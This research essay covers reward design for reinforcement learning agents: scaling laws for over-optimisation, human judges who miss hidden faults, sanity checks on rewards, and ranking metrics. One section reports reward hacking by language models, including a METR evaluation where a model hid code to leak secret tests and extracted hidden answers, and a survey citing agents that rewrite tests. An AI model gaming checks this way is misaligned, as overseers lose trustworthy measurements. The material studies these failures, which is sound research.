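Choosing the best of n reward programs by fitness looks a lot like choosing the best of n answers by proxy score, but this is only an analogy. The KL formula assumes n independent draws from one fixed distribution, while an evolutionary search generates later candidates from earlier winners. Each candidate policy has also completed a full training run on its own reward, so over-optimisation can happen in the inner loop before the outer loop compares candidates. Nobody seems to have measured a or b for human judges who compare robots or cars.

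The location of the peak depends heavily on b. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak would come at 1,400 candidates, well beyond the 112 programs of a full REvolve search. With b = 0.4, it would come at about 12, and by 112 the search would have lost almost a third of its peak improvement. The curve gives designers a good reason to check whether a longer search is still helping, but they can't use it to determine how many candidates are too many.

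### Newer measurements

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in newer methods that tune a language model directly on preferences, without training a separate reward model. The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described these methods well, with GPT-4's judgements of the answers in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not remove the effect and may have made it worse.

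Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had varied without finding a clean rule. In a simplified model where the quality of answers follows a bell curve, they prove that the true improvement can be no larger than

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

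Here σ is the spread in quality between answers, K is the KL divergence that the optimiser may use, and M is the number of comparisons. The constant p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The formula contains two limits, and the lower one applies. With little optimisation, K is the limit, and more optimisation can help. Once K passes roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons, the data become the limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and contain no information about any others. Extra data raise the limit very slowly, because the best of many draws from a bell curve is only slightly better than the best of half as many.

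Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest true score each proxy could reach. This peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), which rises by only 40% over that 500-fold increase in data. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the general pattern of steeply diminishing returns. The pattern also held when noise made a third of the labels wrong.

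If the same rule applied to REvolve, doubling its 1,400 comparisons would raise the limit by about 5%, so collecting more preferences might do little to solve over-optimisation. But Aouad and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues before them, used a model in place of human judges, and they leave tests with real people and full policy training to future work.

### Reward hacking in current language models

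Much of the training of language models now uses automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests or a mathematical answer is correct. These checks look more objective than a reward model, but they can still be proxies. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that a check on the final answer gives the same score to careful reasoning and to a lucky guess with an invented explanation. They sort the resulting failures by what the model exploits:

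- surface features that tend to earn high scores, such as length or agreement with the user
- shortcuts in reasoning that lead to a correct answer without the work
- weaknesses of the judge, for example when a model hides its errors
- the environment itself, as when a coding agent rewrites the tests

Wang and colleagues argue that all of these examples come from compressing complicated human aims into a simple score and then optimising it hard. They rightly call this a hypothesis. It fits them but makes reward hacking sound inevitable, whereas the experiments of Pan and Karwowski show that many wrong rewards do little harm.

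The fourth kind of failure now happens often enough to interfere with measuring what models can do. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the set had over 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR normally reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

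GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how one scores these attempts.

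| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Transformer notes that the usual rule gives a result roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. Counting the cheating as success makes the estimate at least 24 times higher. Leaving out the cheating attempts is no better, because it removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

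METR's result is direct evidence of reward hacking in a recent model, but it doesn't show that more optimisation caused more cheating, because METR tested a finished model and did not compare earlier and later stages of its training. METR also thinks the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

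Any automated search that uses a test suite as its fitness function involves the same scoring decision. If the suite records only whether a candidate passed, an exploit and a legitimate solution that both pass get the same fitness, and the search will keep whichever kind passes more often.

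## What do human judges miss when they choose between trained agents?

Unlike a test suite, a person watching an agent can reject an exploit however high its reward. This is a good reason to put people in the outer loop, but they can only catch faults they can see.

In REvolve's inner loop, Hazra and colleagues trained each driving agent for 500,000 steps, and each humanoid and robot hand for 5 million. If the reward program rewards behavior it shouldn't, the agent has plenty of time to discover that behavior. The judges in the outer loop see only the finished policies. The search keeps whichever policies the judges prefer, and a policy can win their approval by accident, even though REvolve never trains it to do so.

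Suppose a generation contains 16 cars. Eight crash or swerve, four drive well, and four otherwise drive well but pass within a few centimetres of parked cars on the side the camera doesn't cover. The judges rightly reject the first eight. This doubles the share of cars with the hidden fault from a quarter to a half, even though the fault didn't affect the judges' choices. If passing close also lets a car hold a straighter line, its driving will look smoother, and the faulty cars will win comparisons and become the parents of the next generation. If the judges then ask for smoother steering and GPT-4 responds by raising the smoothness weight, new cars may pass even closer.

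### How well do people judge from video?

In a small study in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two members of the team rated 257 clips of trained policies from 22 simulated tasks, without knowing which method had produced each clip. They used five-point scales to rate every clip for completion (whether the robot did the task) and most clips for naturalness (whether it did the task the way the rater expected). The team then compared the completion ratings with the benchmark's scores for the same episodes, after rescaling both to run from 0 to 1. A rank correlation of 1 means that the raters and the benchmark put the clips in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

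| Tasks | Clips | Mean benchmark score | Mean human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (a robot arm moving objects) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo (simple moving bodies) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (a robot arm caring for a patient) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The two low correlations at the bottom have opposite causes. On the care tasks, the raters were too generous. The robot arm reaches the patient and holds a plausible pose, but the camera is often too far away to show whether the tool touches the right spot. Video also can't show how hard the tool presses. One policy for scratching an itch earned at least 75% of the reference reward while at one point pushing on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe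 pain. A viewer might notice odd movement but would need the simulator's records to know the force.

On HumanoidBench, the reference reward was more lenient than the human raters. It rewards upright posture and forward speed, and the policies obtained it by flailing. Of 67 learned policies, nine received more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check that this wasn't a quirk of training, the team wrote two policies by hand, one that hops facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both received about as much reward as the learned ones. Human judges would have improved the search here, because they could see at a glance what the reward got wrong. Of the 73 naturalness ratings on these tasks, 70 were the lowest possible, and the raters were highly confident in every one.

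So people are good at rejecting a humanoid that hops backwards but bad at rejecting an arm that presses too hard. They probably help most when a failure is visible in how the body moves, and least when success depends on a force, a speed or a small gap.

The raters' confidence was a poor indicator of when they were missing something. The average gap between their completion ratings and the benchmark was 0.19 when they reported high confidence, 0.32 for medium and 0.27 for low. The differences between these gaps are well within the statistical uncertainty.

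The vision-language model that judged the same kind of clips was, unlike people, least accurate on the best policies. Human ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.23 on average, whether the policy scored low, medium or high. The model was as accurate as people on poor policies and slightly more accurate on middling ones, but its average error rose to about 0.42 on the best. A search that relies on this model would therefore get its least accurate scores near the end, when it has to tell a good policy from a very good one. The model also scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome. People noticed the problem, and the team rendered those clips again.

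The study has serious limits. The two raters knew its purpose and were more familiar with the tasks than most people. The 95% interval for the care tasks runs from 0.00 to 0.76, so the true correlation could be nearly as high as on Meta-World. HumanoidBench contributes only two tasks. The raters also scored clips one at a time, whereas REvolve's judges choose between two. Judges who see two arms side by side might notice a difference that they would miss in separate clips, though they still couldn't see the force. But the criticism of the HumanoidBench rewards needs little statistical support, because viewers can judge for themselves whether a robot hopping backwards is walking.

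### Faults that the camera hides

Human judges can miss a fault when they see an agent from only one camera angle. In the best-known example, described in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene as visual cues to address this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports that its RLHF agents needed human feedback on less than 1% of what they did.

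This agent trained directly against a model of what people preferred, so every update pushed it towards whatever looked like a grasp. REvolve applies much weaker pressure of this kind, because the judges only choose among finished policies. A false grasp would first have to arise by chance, as a way to earn a reward GPT-4 had written. If one did, the judges would have no better view of it than the people who judged this agent.

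When a robot blocks the camera, a judge's choice depends on how often they assume hidden grasps succeed. Suppose one gripper works in plain sight and holds the object in 70% of trials, while another blocks the camera and holds it in 30%. A judge who assumes that hidden grasps succeed 80% of the time will prefer the second gripper, while a judge who knows the true rate will prefer the first, even though both see the same footage. Counting every hidden grasp as a failure would remove the advantage of blocking the camera, but it would also favour a robot that wastes time holding each object up to the camera.

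Judges also miss rare faults. If a REvolve program appears in 25 comparisons, with clips of about 35 seconds, judges see less than 15 minutes of its driving, even if no clip repeats. If the car does something dangerous once an hour on average, there is a 78% chance that no judge sees it. About half of the 16 programs in a generation could have such a fault without anyone noticing a difference, so selection would do almost nothing to remove it.

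### Choosing the luckiest reward

Judges' choices are partly random even when a clip shows everything that matters, so a search that picks the highest-rated candidate is partly selecting for lucky ratings.

Suppose all 16 new programs in a generation are equally good, so that each of a program's 25 comparisons is a coin toss. The share of comparisons that a program wins then has a standard error of

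√(0.5 · 0.5 / 25) = 0.1

Many programs will therefore win 40% or 60% of their comparisons by chance alone. Near even odds, one Elo point changes the expected score by ln(10)/1600, or about 0.00144, so an error of 0.1 in the share of wins shifts the rating by roughly 70 points. The highest of 16 random draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking program will seem about 1.77 × 70 ≈ 120 points better than it is. A lead of that size corresponds to winning two-thirds of its comparisons with the others, but the program would really win half.

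This calculation assumes that the rating is the best fit to the 25 results, that the opponents' ratings are known exactly, that there are no ties, that the 16 errors are independent and that the Elo curve is a straight line. REvolve's own updates are more conservative. With K = 32, the same assumptions give an error of about 50 points instead of 70, and the luckiest of the 16 programs would be overrated by about 90 points. But these updates also shrink real differences. After 25 comparisons, the ratings reflect only about 70% of the true gap between a program and its opponents, so the judges can tell programs apart about as well as before.

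In practice, some programs really are better than others. If their true ratings vary with a standard deviation of 50 points, and the error is 70, the top-rated program will look about 150 points better than average but really be only about 50 points better. With perfect judges, the search would find one about 90 points better. Selection still helps, but noise removes over a third of the possible gain. Noise also lets bad programs survive, since a program that is truly 70 points worse than another still gets the higher rating about one time in four.

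Noise is a smaller worry than a blind spot, because it doesn't favour any particular fault and more judging reduces it. With 100 appearances per program, the error would halve. But a hundred people watching from the same camera angle would still not see what is behind the gripper. New comparisons also correct inflated ratings, so Hazra and colleagues had good reason to use new judges in their final evaluation. Those judges could rate the chosen policy more fairly, but they couldn't recover a better one that the search had dropped through bad luck.

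### Rewards that suit one learner

Judges approve a policy, and the policy depends on the learning algorithm as well as the reward. Nobody can tell from a video whether the same reward would work with another algorithm.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested how often it does. The 92% figure for trial-and-error design comes from their survey of only 24 people. Their main experiment used the grid world of Singh and colleagues, in which an agent has to drink before it can eat. They tried 5,196 reward functions, each of which assigns one number to each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They trained ten agents on each reward function, then repeated the experiment with different training settings.

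One of these settings was the discount factor, which determines how much an agent values later rewards. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 20 steps away keeps 82% of its value, but with 0.8 it keeps about 1%. One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 in every other state. Over a full training run, agents with this reward function spent 5,000 to 20,000 steps free of hunger when the factor was 0.99, and 87,000 to 102,000 when it was 0.8.

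The rankings of the rewards barely carried over from one training setting to another either. For a random pair of reward functions, two settings would produce the same order only 52% to 56% of the time, ignoring ties, compared with 50% by chance. Booth and colleagues also compared four learning algorithms on 107 expert-written rewards. Those rankings were mostly unrelated too, and even the closest match, between PPO and A2C, was weak.

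These results probably overstate the problem for other tasks. The experiments used only one small world, and each score counts success over the whole of training, so a reward that agents learn from slowly ranks low even if they end up behaving well. Averages over ten agents are also noisy, which makes any two rankings look less alike. Still, rewards that work well with one learner can clearly fail with another.

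Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience to write a reward for the same world and choose an algorithm. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easiest layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. The test is harsh because participants were asked only to train one good agent, so they had no reason to care about other algorithms.

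The participants' other, more worrying mistake was that most of them scored each state by how good it seemed, forgetting that the agent adds the scores up. A reward was valid if the best policy under it was as good as the best policy for the real task. Of the 30 rewards, 25 were valid when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 when they were in opposite corners. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and negative rewards for the other two states. This ranks the states sensibly by how pleasant they are, but the best policy under it is to stand at the water and drink forever. A participant who tested such a reward in an easy layout could see an agent that ate and drank as intended.

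REvolve trains every candidate for a task with the same algorithm and settings, so its search can fit rewards to that particular setup. This isn't a problem if only the trained policy will be used. But someone who uses the winning reward code to train a larger network for longer can't assume that the judges' approval still applies.

### REvolve on unfamiliar roads

Hazra and colleagues tested whether their winning driving reward works in new places by using it to train new policies from scratch in two other simulated environments. This tests the reward rather than the original car. The first environment had marked lanes and a different landscape, but similar traffic. The second had more traffic, with several cars manoeuvring. The scores come from the hand-written fitness formula, not from judges.

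| Driver | First environment: score | Steps driven, of 1,500 | Second environment: score | Steps driven, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.95 | 1,500 | 0.75 | 1,000 |
| REvolve | 0.86 | 1,146 | 0.68 | 135 |
| Eureka | 0.73 | 759 | 0.57 | 99 |
| Expert reward | 0.71 | 710 | 0.48 | 71 |

In the second environment, REvolve's car scores 0.68 to the human's 0.75 but lasts only 135 steps to the human's 1,000. The score must be an average over the steps the car actually drove, because it could not otherwise be so high. A crash counts as −1 for a single step, so it lowers the average over 135 steps by little more than 0.01. If the missing steps counted as zero, REvolve's score would fall to about 0.09. It would still come first among the trained cars, ahead of Eureka at 0.06 and the expert reward at 0.03, but all three would be far below the human.

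The formula may also underrate the human driver, who scored 0.95 in light traffic but only 0.75 in heavy traffic, without crashing in either. It deducts points for driving below 8 metres per second, which a careful driver sometimes has to do among manoeuvring cars.

Hazra and colleagues suggest that the policy's vision system is to blame, because it handles changes over time poorly and sometimes fails to detect oncoming cars. That is plausible, since the policy receives only four stacked camera frames at a time. It would also explain why all three rewards did so badly, because a better reward can't make up for a failure to detect oncoming cars.

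The reward program may have contributed, however. It has no term for the distance to other vehicles, so it does not penalise near misses. It gives −10 whenever the car drives below 4.5 metres per second and −100 for a collision, but then limits the total to between −1 and 1, so both penalties become −1. A car that slows to a crawl to wait for a gap in traffic therefore loses as much at every step as it would lose once by crashing. Crashing is still worse overall if the wait is short, because it ends the run and forfeits all later rewards, but the program discourages the caution that heavy traffic requires. The expert reward does penalise getting close to obstacles, and the car trained on it lasted an even shorter time, so a distance term alone would not have solved the problem. Training the same policy network with the two penalties kept apart would show how much they matter.

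The judges who chose this reward could not have noticed any of this, because they watched cars in a neighbourhood where waiting was rarely necessary and the program worked well.

### When judges disagree

People may want different things when they judge how a humanoid should walk or how briskly a car should drive. In such cases there may be no single right answer for the judges to find, though we have assumed one so far.

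Low agreement between two people doesn't prove that their tastes differ. People with identical taste who each picked the wrong clip 12% of the time would agree on 79% of pairs, as often as the people in the Gran Turismo study did. To tell differences in taste from mistakes, researchers have to show people the same clip twice, as the BIRD team did.

| | Same rater, same clip twice | Two raters, same clip |
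|---|---|---|
| Completion | 0.91 (19 pairs) | 0.83 (24 pairs) |
| Naturalness | 0.71 (16 pairs) | 0.54 (17 pairs) |

These are rank correlations. The raters were less consistent with themselves on naturalness, which accounts for part of their disagreement with each other. Dividing the second column by the first crudely corrects for this and gives 0.91 for completion and 0.76 for naturalness. The raters seem to have had somewhat different ideas of what looks natural, though 17 clips is a small sample. However, they gave exactly the same score more often for naturalness (53% of the clips) than for completion (42%).

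REvolve's ratings can't distinguish differences in taste between judges from slips by individual judges. Suppose car A wins 60% of its comparisons with car B, which puts it about 70 points ahead. Every judge might slightly prefer A but sometimes choose B. Or six of ten judges might always prefer A because it is brisk, while the other four always prefer B because A makes them feel sick. Both cases produce the same ratings, so the same reward function survives.

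In the second case, a third car might drive a little less briskly and make nobody sick. The six would still vote for A and the four would still vote against it, so A would win 60% of the time. A vote counts the same whether the judge's preference is mild or strong. If the designer wants passengers to arrive without feeling ill, the car that wins most comparisons is the wrong choice, even though every judge voted honestly and had full information.

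## How can a misaligned reward be recognised?

A designer can examine the reward program before any training, while judges see only what a trained agent does. Reading the code takes minutes, and using it to score stored rollouts takes seconds. Retraining with new seeds or in a new environment can take days, so it makes sense to try the quick checks first.

### Reading the code

A careful reader can spot a term with the wrong sign, like the backwards speed term in REvolve's best driving reward, or notice that nothing in the program measures passenger comfort. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) turned this kind of reading into eight sanity checks in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They applied the checks to rewards from 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of the papers in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers.

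| Check | Sign of trouble | Found in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving, not an outcome | at least 13 of 19 |
| Preference order | A clearly worse drive gets a higher total | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more crashes than people would | 9 of 9 |
| Learnable loophole | Agents repeat bad behaviour that the reward pays for | a racing car that kept to the middle of the track |
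| Missing attribute | Something that matters has no term | not counted |
| Redundant attribute | Two terms measure the same outcome | not counted |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer tuned the reward until the agent did well | 8 of 8 |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits details such as the discount factor | 9 of 10 |

Knox and colleagues consider a reward function faulty if it fails any check up to and including the one for loopholes, and treat failing a later check as a warning.

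The preference check compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Almost everyone would prefer the parked car. The total reward for both cases could be estimated for nine of the reward functions, and seven of these gave the higher total to the car that crashed.

The risk check works out how often a car may crash before the reward favours leaving it parked. Suppose a reward gives a total of 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash halfway. If a share p of trips succeeds, driving and staying parked are worth the same when

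10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 5/6. The reward therefore favours driving as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. With trips of 10 kilometres, that is one crash every 55 kilometres.

Even the strictest of the nine rewards would have favoured a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety doesn't apply, but safety matters for the other eight.

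The reward above would need a crash penalty of about a million points to require a million kilometres between crashes, but an agent that still drives badly could learn from such a large penalty never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that can already drive, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

REvolve's best driving reward, as printed, fails the preference check because it penalises each slow step as much as a crash. If nothing ends the run early, a car that stays parked for 1,000 steps gets −1,000, while a car that crashes on its first step gets −1. REvolve's automatic fitness formula, which is supposed to make up for such faults, has the same problem. It apparently averages over the steps driven and counts a crash as −1, so a car that drove perfectly for 500 steps and then crashed would score 499/501, or 0.996.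 A parked car would score less because the formula deducts points for low speed. Human judges would surely choose the parked car, which is a good argument for letting them decide the fitness.

Evolutionary reward search is automated trial and error, so the warning about trial-and-error design applies to every reward it finds. The reward may suit only the learner used in the search. Knox and colleagues don't object to tuning shaping terms if a separate function measures the true outcomes. In a reward search, only the fitness function can do this, so its code needs to be read as carefully as the winning reward.

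Even readable code doesn't show which behaviour earns the highest total. Changing the value of a lap from 0.49 points to 0.51 barely alters the delivery robot's reward code, but it changes which behaviour is best. Finding that behaviour required knowing everything the robot could do in 12 minutes, and nobody can list everything a car could do in traffic. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of rewards for driving, raises this objection to the eight checks, calling it impractical to verify by hand whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour in such a complex setting.

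### Scoring stored rollouts

Like the Gran Turismo system, CARD tests rewards on recorded runs before training. It writes one reward per round and trains on a revised reward only if it passes the test. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, call a reward order-preserving if every successful run gets more reward per step than every failed run. In practice, CARD accepts a reward if a large enough share of successful runs, apparently 80%, outscore the failed ones. Otherwise it skips training and adds the result, with details of two of the runs, to the next prompt.

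Sun and colleagues compare average reward per step because an episode often ends as soon as the agent succeeds, so failed runs last longer and can collect more reward in total. But the agent learns to maximise the total, not the average. Suppose one robot opens a door in 50 steps, earning 0.8 per step, while another hovers beside the handle for 200 steps at 0.5 per step. The robot that opens the door has the higher average, so the reward function passes the test. But its total is 40 and the hovering robot's is 100, so training favours hovering. With a discount factor of 0.99, the totals are about 32 and 43, so hovering still earns more. A designer who uses this test should compare the totals too.

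CARD did about as well as, or better than, Eureka and the other methods compared on 12 manipulation tasks. When Sun and colleagues removed the feedback from this test on three tasks, performance fell on all three. However, CARD revised each reward only twice in the main experiments, so the test had few chances to prevent a wasted training run. The test also needs recorded successes and failures, and a way to tell them apart. In the BIRD benchmark, CARD could apply the test only to the Meta-World tasks, which have a success flag, and it accepted every reward on the other tasks.

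In Zhao and colleagues' crowd-navigation experiments, CARD's robot reached its goal in 91.4% of trials with randomised pedestrians. Eureka, which doesn't screen rewards for quality before training, did worse, and EvoNav, which does, did better. The three systems differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that screening helps.

### How much do the rankings agree?

Instead of a pass-or-fail test, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, used a score called the trajectory alignment coefficient, which measures how closely a reward's ranking of recorded runs agrees with a person's.

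Suppose people rank four recorded drives A, B, C and D, from best to worst, and the reward gives them totals of 9, 10, 5 and 1. Four drives make six pairs. The reward agrees with the people on five of the pairs and disagrees on A and B. Kendall's tau, the statistic behind the coefficient, is the difference between these counts divided by the number of pairs:

(5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67

Complete agreement gives 1 and a fully reversed ranking gives −1. The version that Muslimani and colleagues use also allows for ties:

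(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only by the reward, and Y is the number tied only by the person. If the reward gave 10 to both A and B, the coefficient would be 5/√(6 × 5), or 0.91. The filter that Ma and colleagues used for Gran Turismo is the same measure without the correction for ties.

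The coefficient counts every disagreement equally, however serious. Muslimani and colleagues illustrate this with a reward that gives 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. They add a driver who succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time. This driver averages 4 points, so the reward ranks it above the parked car, though most people would prefer the parked car. The reward ranks the other five pairs correctly, so the coefficient is again 0.67. A designer needs to look at the pairs as well as the coefficient, because the disagreement over A and B may be about two perfectly good drives, while this one is about whether a one-in-ten chance of a crash is acceptable.

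One advantage of the coefficient is that harmless changes to a reward don't affect it. The safe shaping rewards of Ng, Harada and Russell add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at each step from state s to state s′, where Φ is any score for states and γ is the discount factor. Over a whole run, these additions cancel to leave only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. If both runs in a pair start in the same state, their totals shift equally and their ranking doesn't change. CARD's averages lack this guarantee, because an equal shift in the total changes the average of a short run more than that of a long one.

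### Does the coefficient help designers?

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning, who had to choose the better of two rewards for the hungry-and-thirsty grid world. They chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% when they also saw the coefficients. The researchers generated the "expert" ranking behind those coefficients from the task's success measure, not from a person's judgments, and used the same measure to determine which reward was better. The study therefore shows that people can make good use of the coefficient when the preferences behind it are perfect.

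A follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used real judgements and a harder task. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of clips of a simulated spacecraft landing, and 11 practitioners then adjusted the eight weights of a reward to match these preferences. All 11 could see the totals their reward gave the clips, and six could also see the coefficient. Agents trained on these six people's rewards landed on the pad in 63% of trials on average, compared with 20% for the other five.

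This result is encouraging for such a simple aid, since the group without the coefficient lacked only information it could have counted for itself. However, that group's standard error was also 0.20. With five people and success rates between 0 and 1, this is possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four people's rewards almost never did. If one of those four rewards had also worked, the gap between the groups would have halved.

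Participants who had the coefficient still changed their weights 44 times on average, so Muslimani and colleagues trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of it directly. A reward trained this way should score well on the preferences it was trained on, so a high coefficient on those preferences is no longer independent evidence. The designer needs to keep some preferences back for testing. An evolutionary search that selects rewards by their coefficient has the same problem.

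It is unclear how many preferences a reliable test needs. In the grid world, coefficients from 12 ranked runs (66 pairs) closely matched those from 1,200 runs. The Gran Turismo filter needed around 100 preferences to predict which trained agents would win, a harder task than reproducing the coefficient from a larger sample. Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing runs that differ clearly in behaviour, such as runs by partly trained agents with different rewards.

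### When every reward passes

Badly chosen runs can make the test useless. One check in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* rejected none of about 600 candidate rewards. It only required a reward to give a scripted expert a higher score than a random policy.

Even so, not all the candidates were good. When Eureka, run without this check, produced a batch of eight rewards for pressing a button, the best led to a policy that succeeded 89% of the time and the worst to one that never succeeded. But almost any reward for moving towards the button will be higher for an expert than for an arm that moves at random.

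Two versions of the search that differed only in whether they used the check scored equally well. When the team removed the check from a later version, the score fell by 0.12, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The check had rejected nothing, so the fall was either due to chance or caused by removing the expert's runs, which the team had also been showing to the language model and the judge.

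A tougher test would compare the expert with behaviour that might exploit the reward. For the car, the designer could record half an hour of circling a roundabout and see whether it earns more than a proper trip of the same length. To check for loopholes, Knox and colleagues similarly recommend taking a run that contains the bad behaviour, changing it just enough to remove that behaviour, and comparing the total rewards. But someone has to think of the exploit or have seen it already. Rejected policies from earlier rounds of the search could be a good source of examples, because they already exist and some will have failed in ways nobody would have thought of.

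### Comparing a reward with a reference

Many test environments come with a hand-written reference reward, so a designer can measure how far a new reward is from it. Comparing the raw reward values would be misleading, because doubling a reward or adding potential-based shaping changes the values but not the best policy. EPIC, a distance measure that Gleave and colleagues published in 2021, is unaffected by either change.

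EPIC first adjusts both rewards for the average reward available from the states before and after each step, which cancels out any safe shaping. It then computes the correlation ρ between the adjusted rewards over a sample of steps and converts it into a distance:

√((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 if the adjusted rewards always rise and fall in proportion, about 0.71 if they are unrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites. A distance of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of 0.92.

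The BIRD team used EPIC, a measure of distance between reward functions, to track Eureka, RDA, CARD and an automatic version of the Gran Turismo system through five rounds of search. On the ten Meta-World tasks, the Gran Turismo system's rewards were about 0.3 from the reference reward, those of the other three methods about 0.2, and random rewards 0.65. Some of this closeness may be because the language model had already seen these public benchmarks.

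More rounds generally didn't bring the rewards closer to the reference. On Meta-World, the average distance rose slightly for all four methods. Of the 40 combinations of method and task, the distance clearly rose in ten and clearly fell in one. On four tasks with simpler simulated bodies, the rewards from Eureka and RDA moved further from the reference, and those from the Gran Turismo system stayed at about the same distance. Only CARD's rewards moved closer, mainly because its first rewards on two of the tasks were little better than random.

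The distance also did not predict how well the trained policies scored. Across tasks, the rank correlation between distance and score was −0.08 on Meta-World and +0.08 on the simpler bodies, although it was stronger on some individual tasks. The search was finding rewards that taught the agent better, and such rewards did not have to resemble the reference. This fits the older finding that the best reward for a limited learner can differ from the designer's objective.

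Even if distance from the reference reward predicted the score, a small distance would be weak evidence of alignment, because the reference itself may be hackable. HumanoidBench's reference reward for walking gives a high reward for hopping backwards. A candidate at distance 0 from it would have the same fault, and a candidate that corrected it would be further away.

The result also depends on which steps go into the sample. The BIRD team took 1,024 steps from the runs of a competent policy, so the distances cover the states a successful agent visits. If two rewards differ only in how they score a strange behaviour that never appears in those runs, they will look identical. Small differences can also matter a great deal, as with the value of the delivery robot's laps.

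### Testing after training

A trained policy may behave badly because the reward is misaligned or because training failed to find behaviour that scores well. To tell which, the designer can score a good run, such as a human drive, with the same reward. If the bad policy scores higher than the human, the reward is at fault. If it scores lower, the training fell short, though the reward could still have other faults. Of the eight driving papers with shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues checked, only three had reported the reward totals needed for this comparison.

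A policy that behaves well needs testing too, and different tests expose different problems.

| Test | What it can expose | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds | a reward that won through one lucky training run | a fault that the score doesn't measure |
| Longer training or another algorithm | a reward that works only with the search's own training setup | exploits that none of the learners finds |
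| New environments | a missing term that didn't matter during the search | situations that nobody thought to build |
| Fresh judges | a rating inflated by luck | anything the video doesn't show |
| Simulator measurements | harm that is invisible on video | quantities that nobody recorded |

Retraining with new random seeds is the easiest check to justify. If a reward produces a good policy in only one training run out of three, it could still look good in a single run, but the chance that it looks good in five runs in a row is 0.4%. In the spacecraft study, Muslimani and colleagues trained five agents on each reward and judged it by 125 landings from several points late in training.

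Testing a reward with several algorithms can take a lot of computation. In the grid-world study, Muslimani and colleagues used three algorithms with 18 settings each and ten seeds per setting, which meant 540 agents per reward. Each of REvolve's driving policies takes about 50 processor-hours, so the same test would take 27,000, nearly five times as many as the whole search. But three algorithms with one setting and three seeds each would take only 450 processor-hours, which seems reasonable for a reward that someone intends to reuse.

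Designers often train the final agent for longer than the agents in the search, as in the Gran Turismo study. The agent may start to over-optimise the reward during the extra training, so the designer needs a separate measure of its driving, such as completed trips or new human comparisons.

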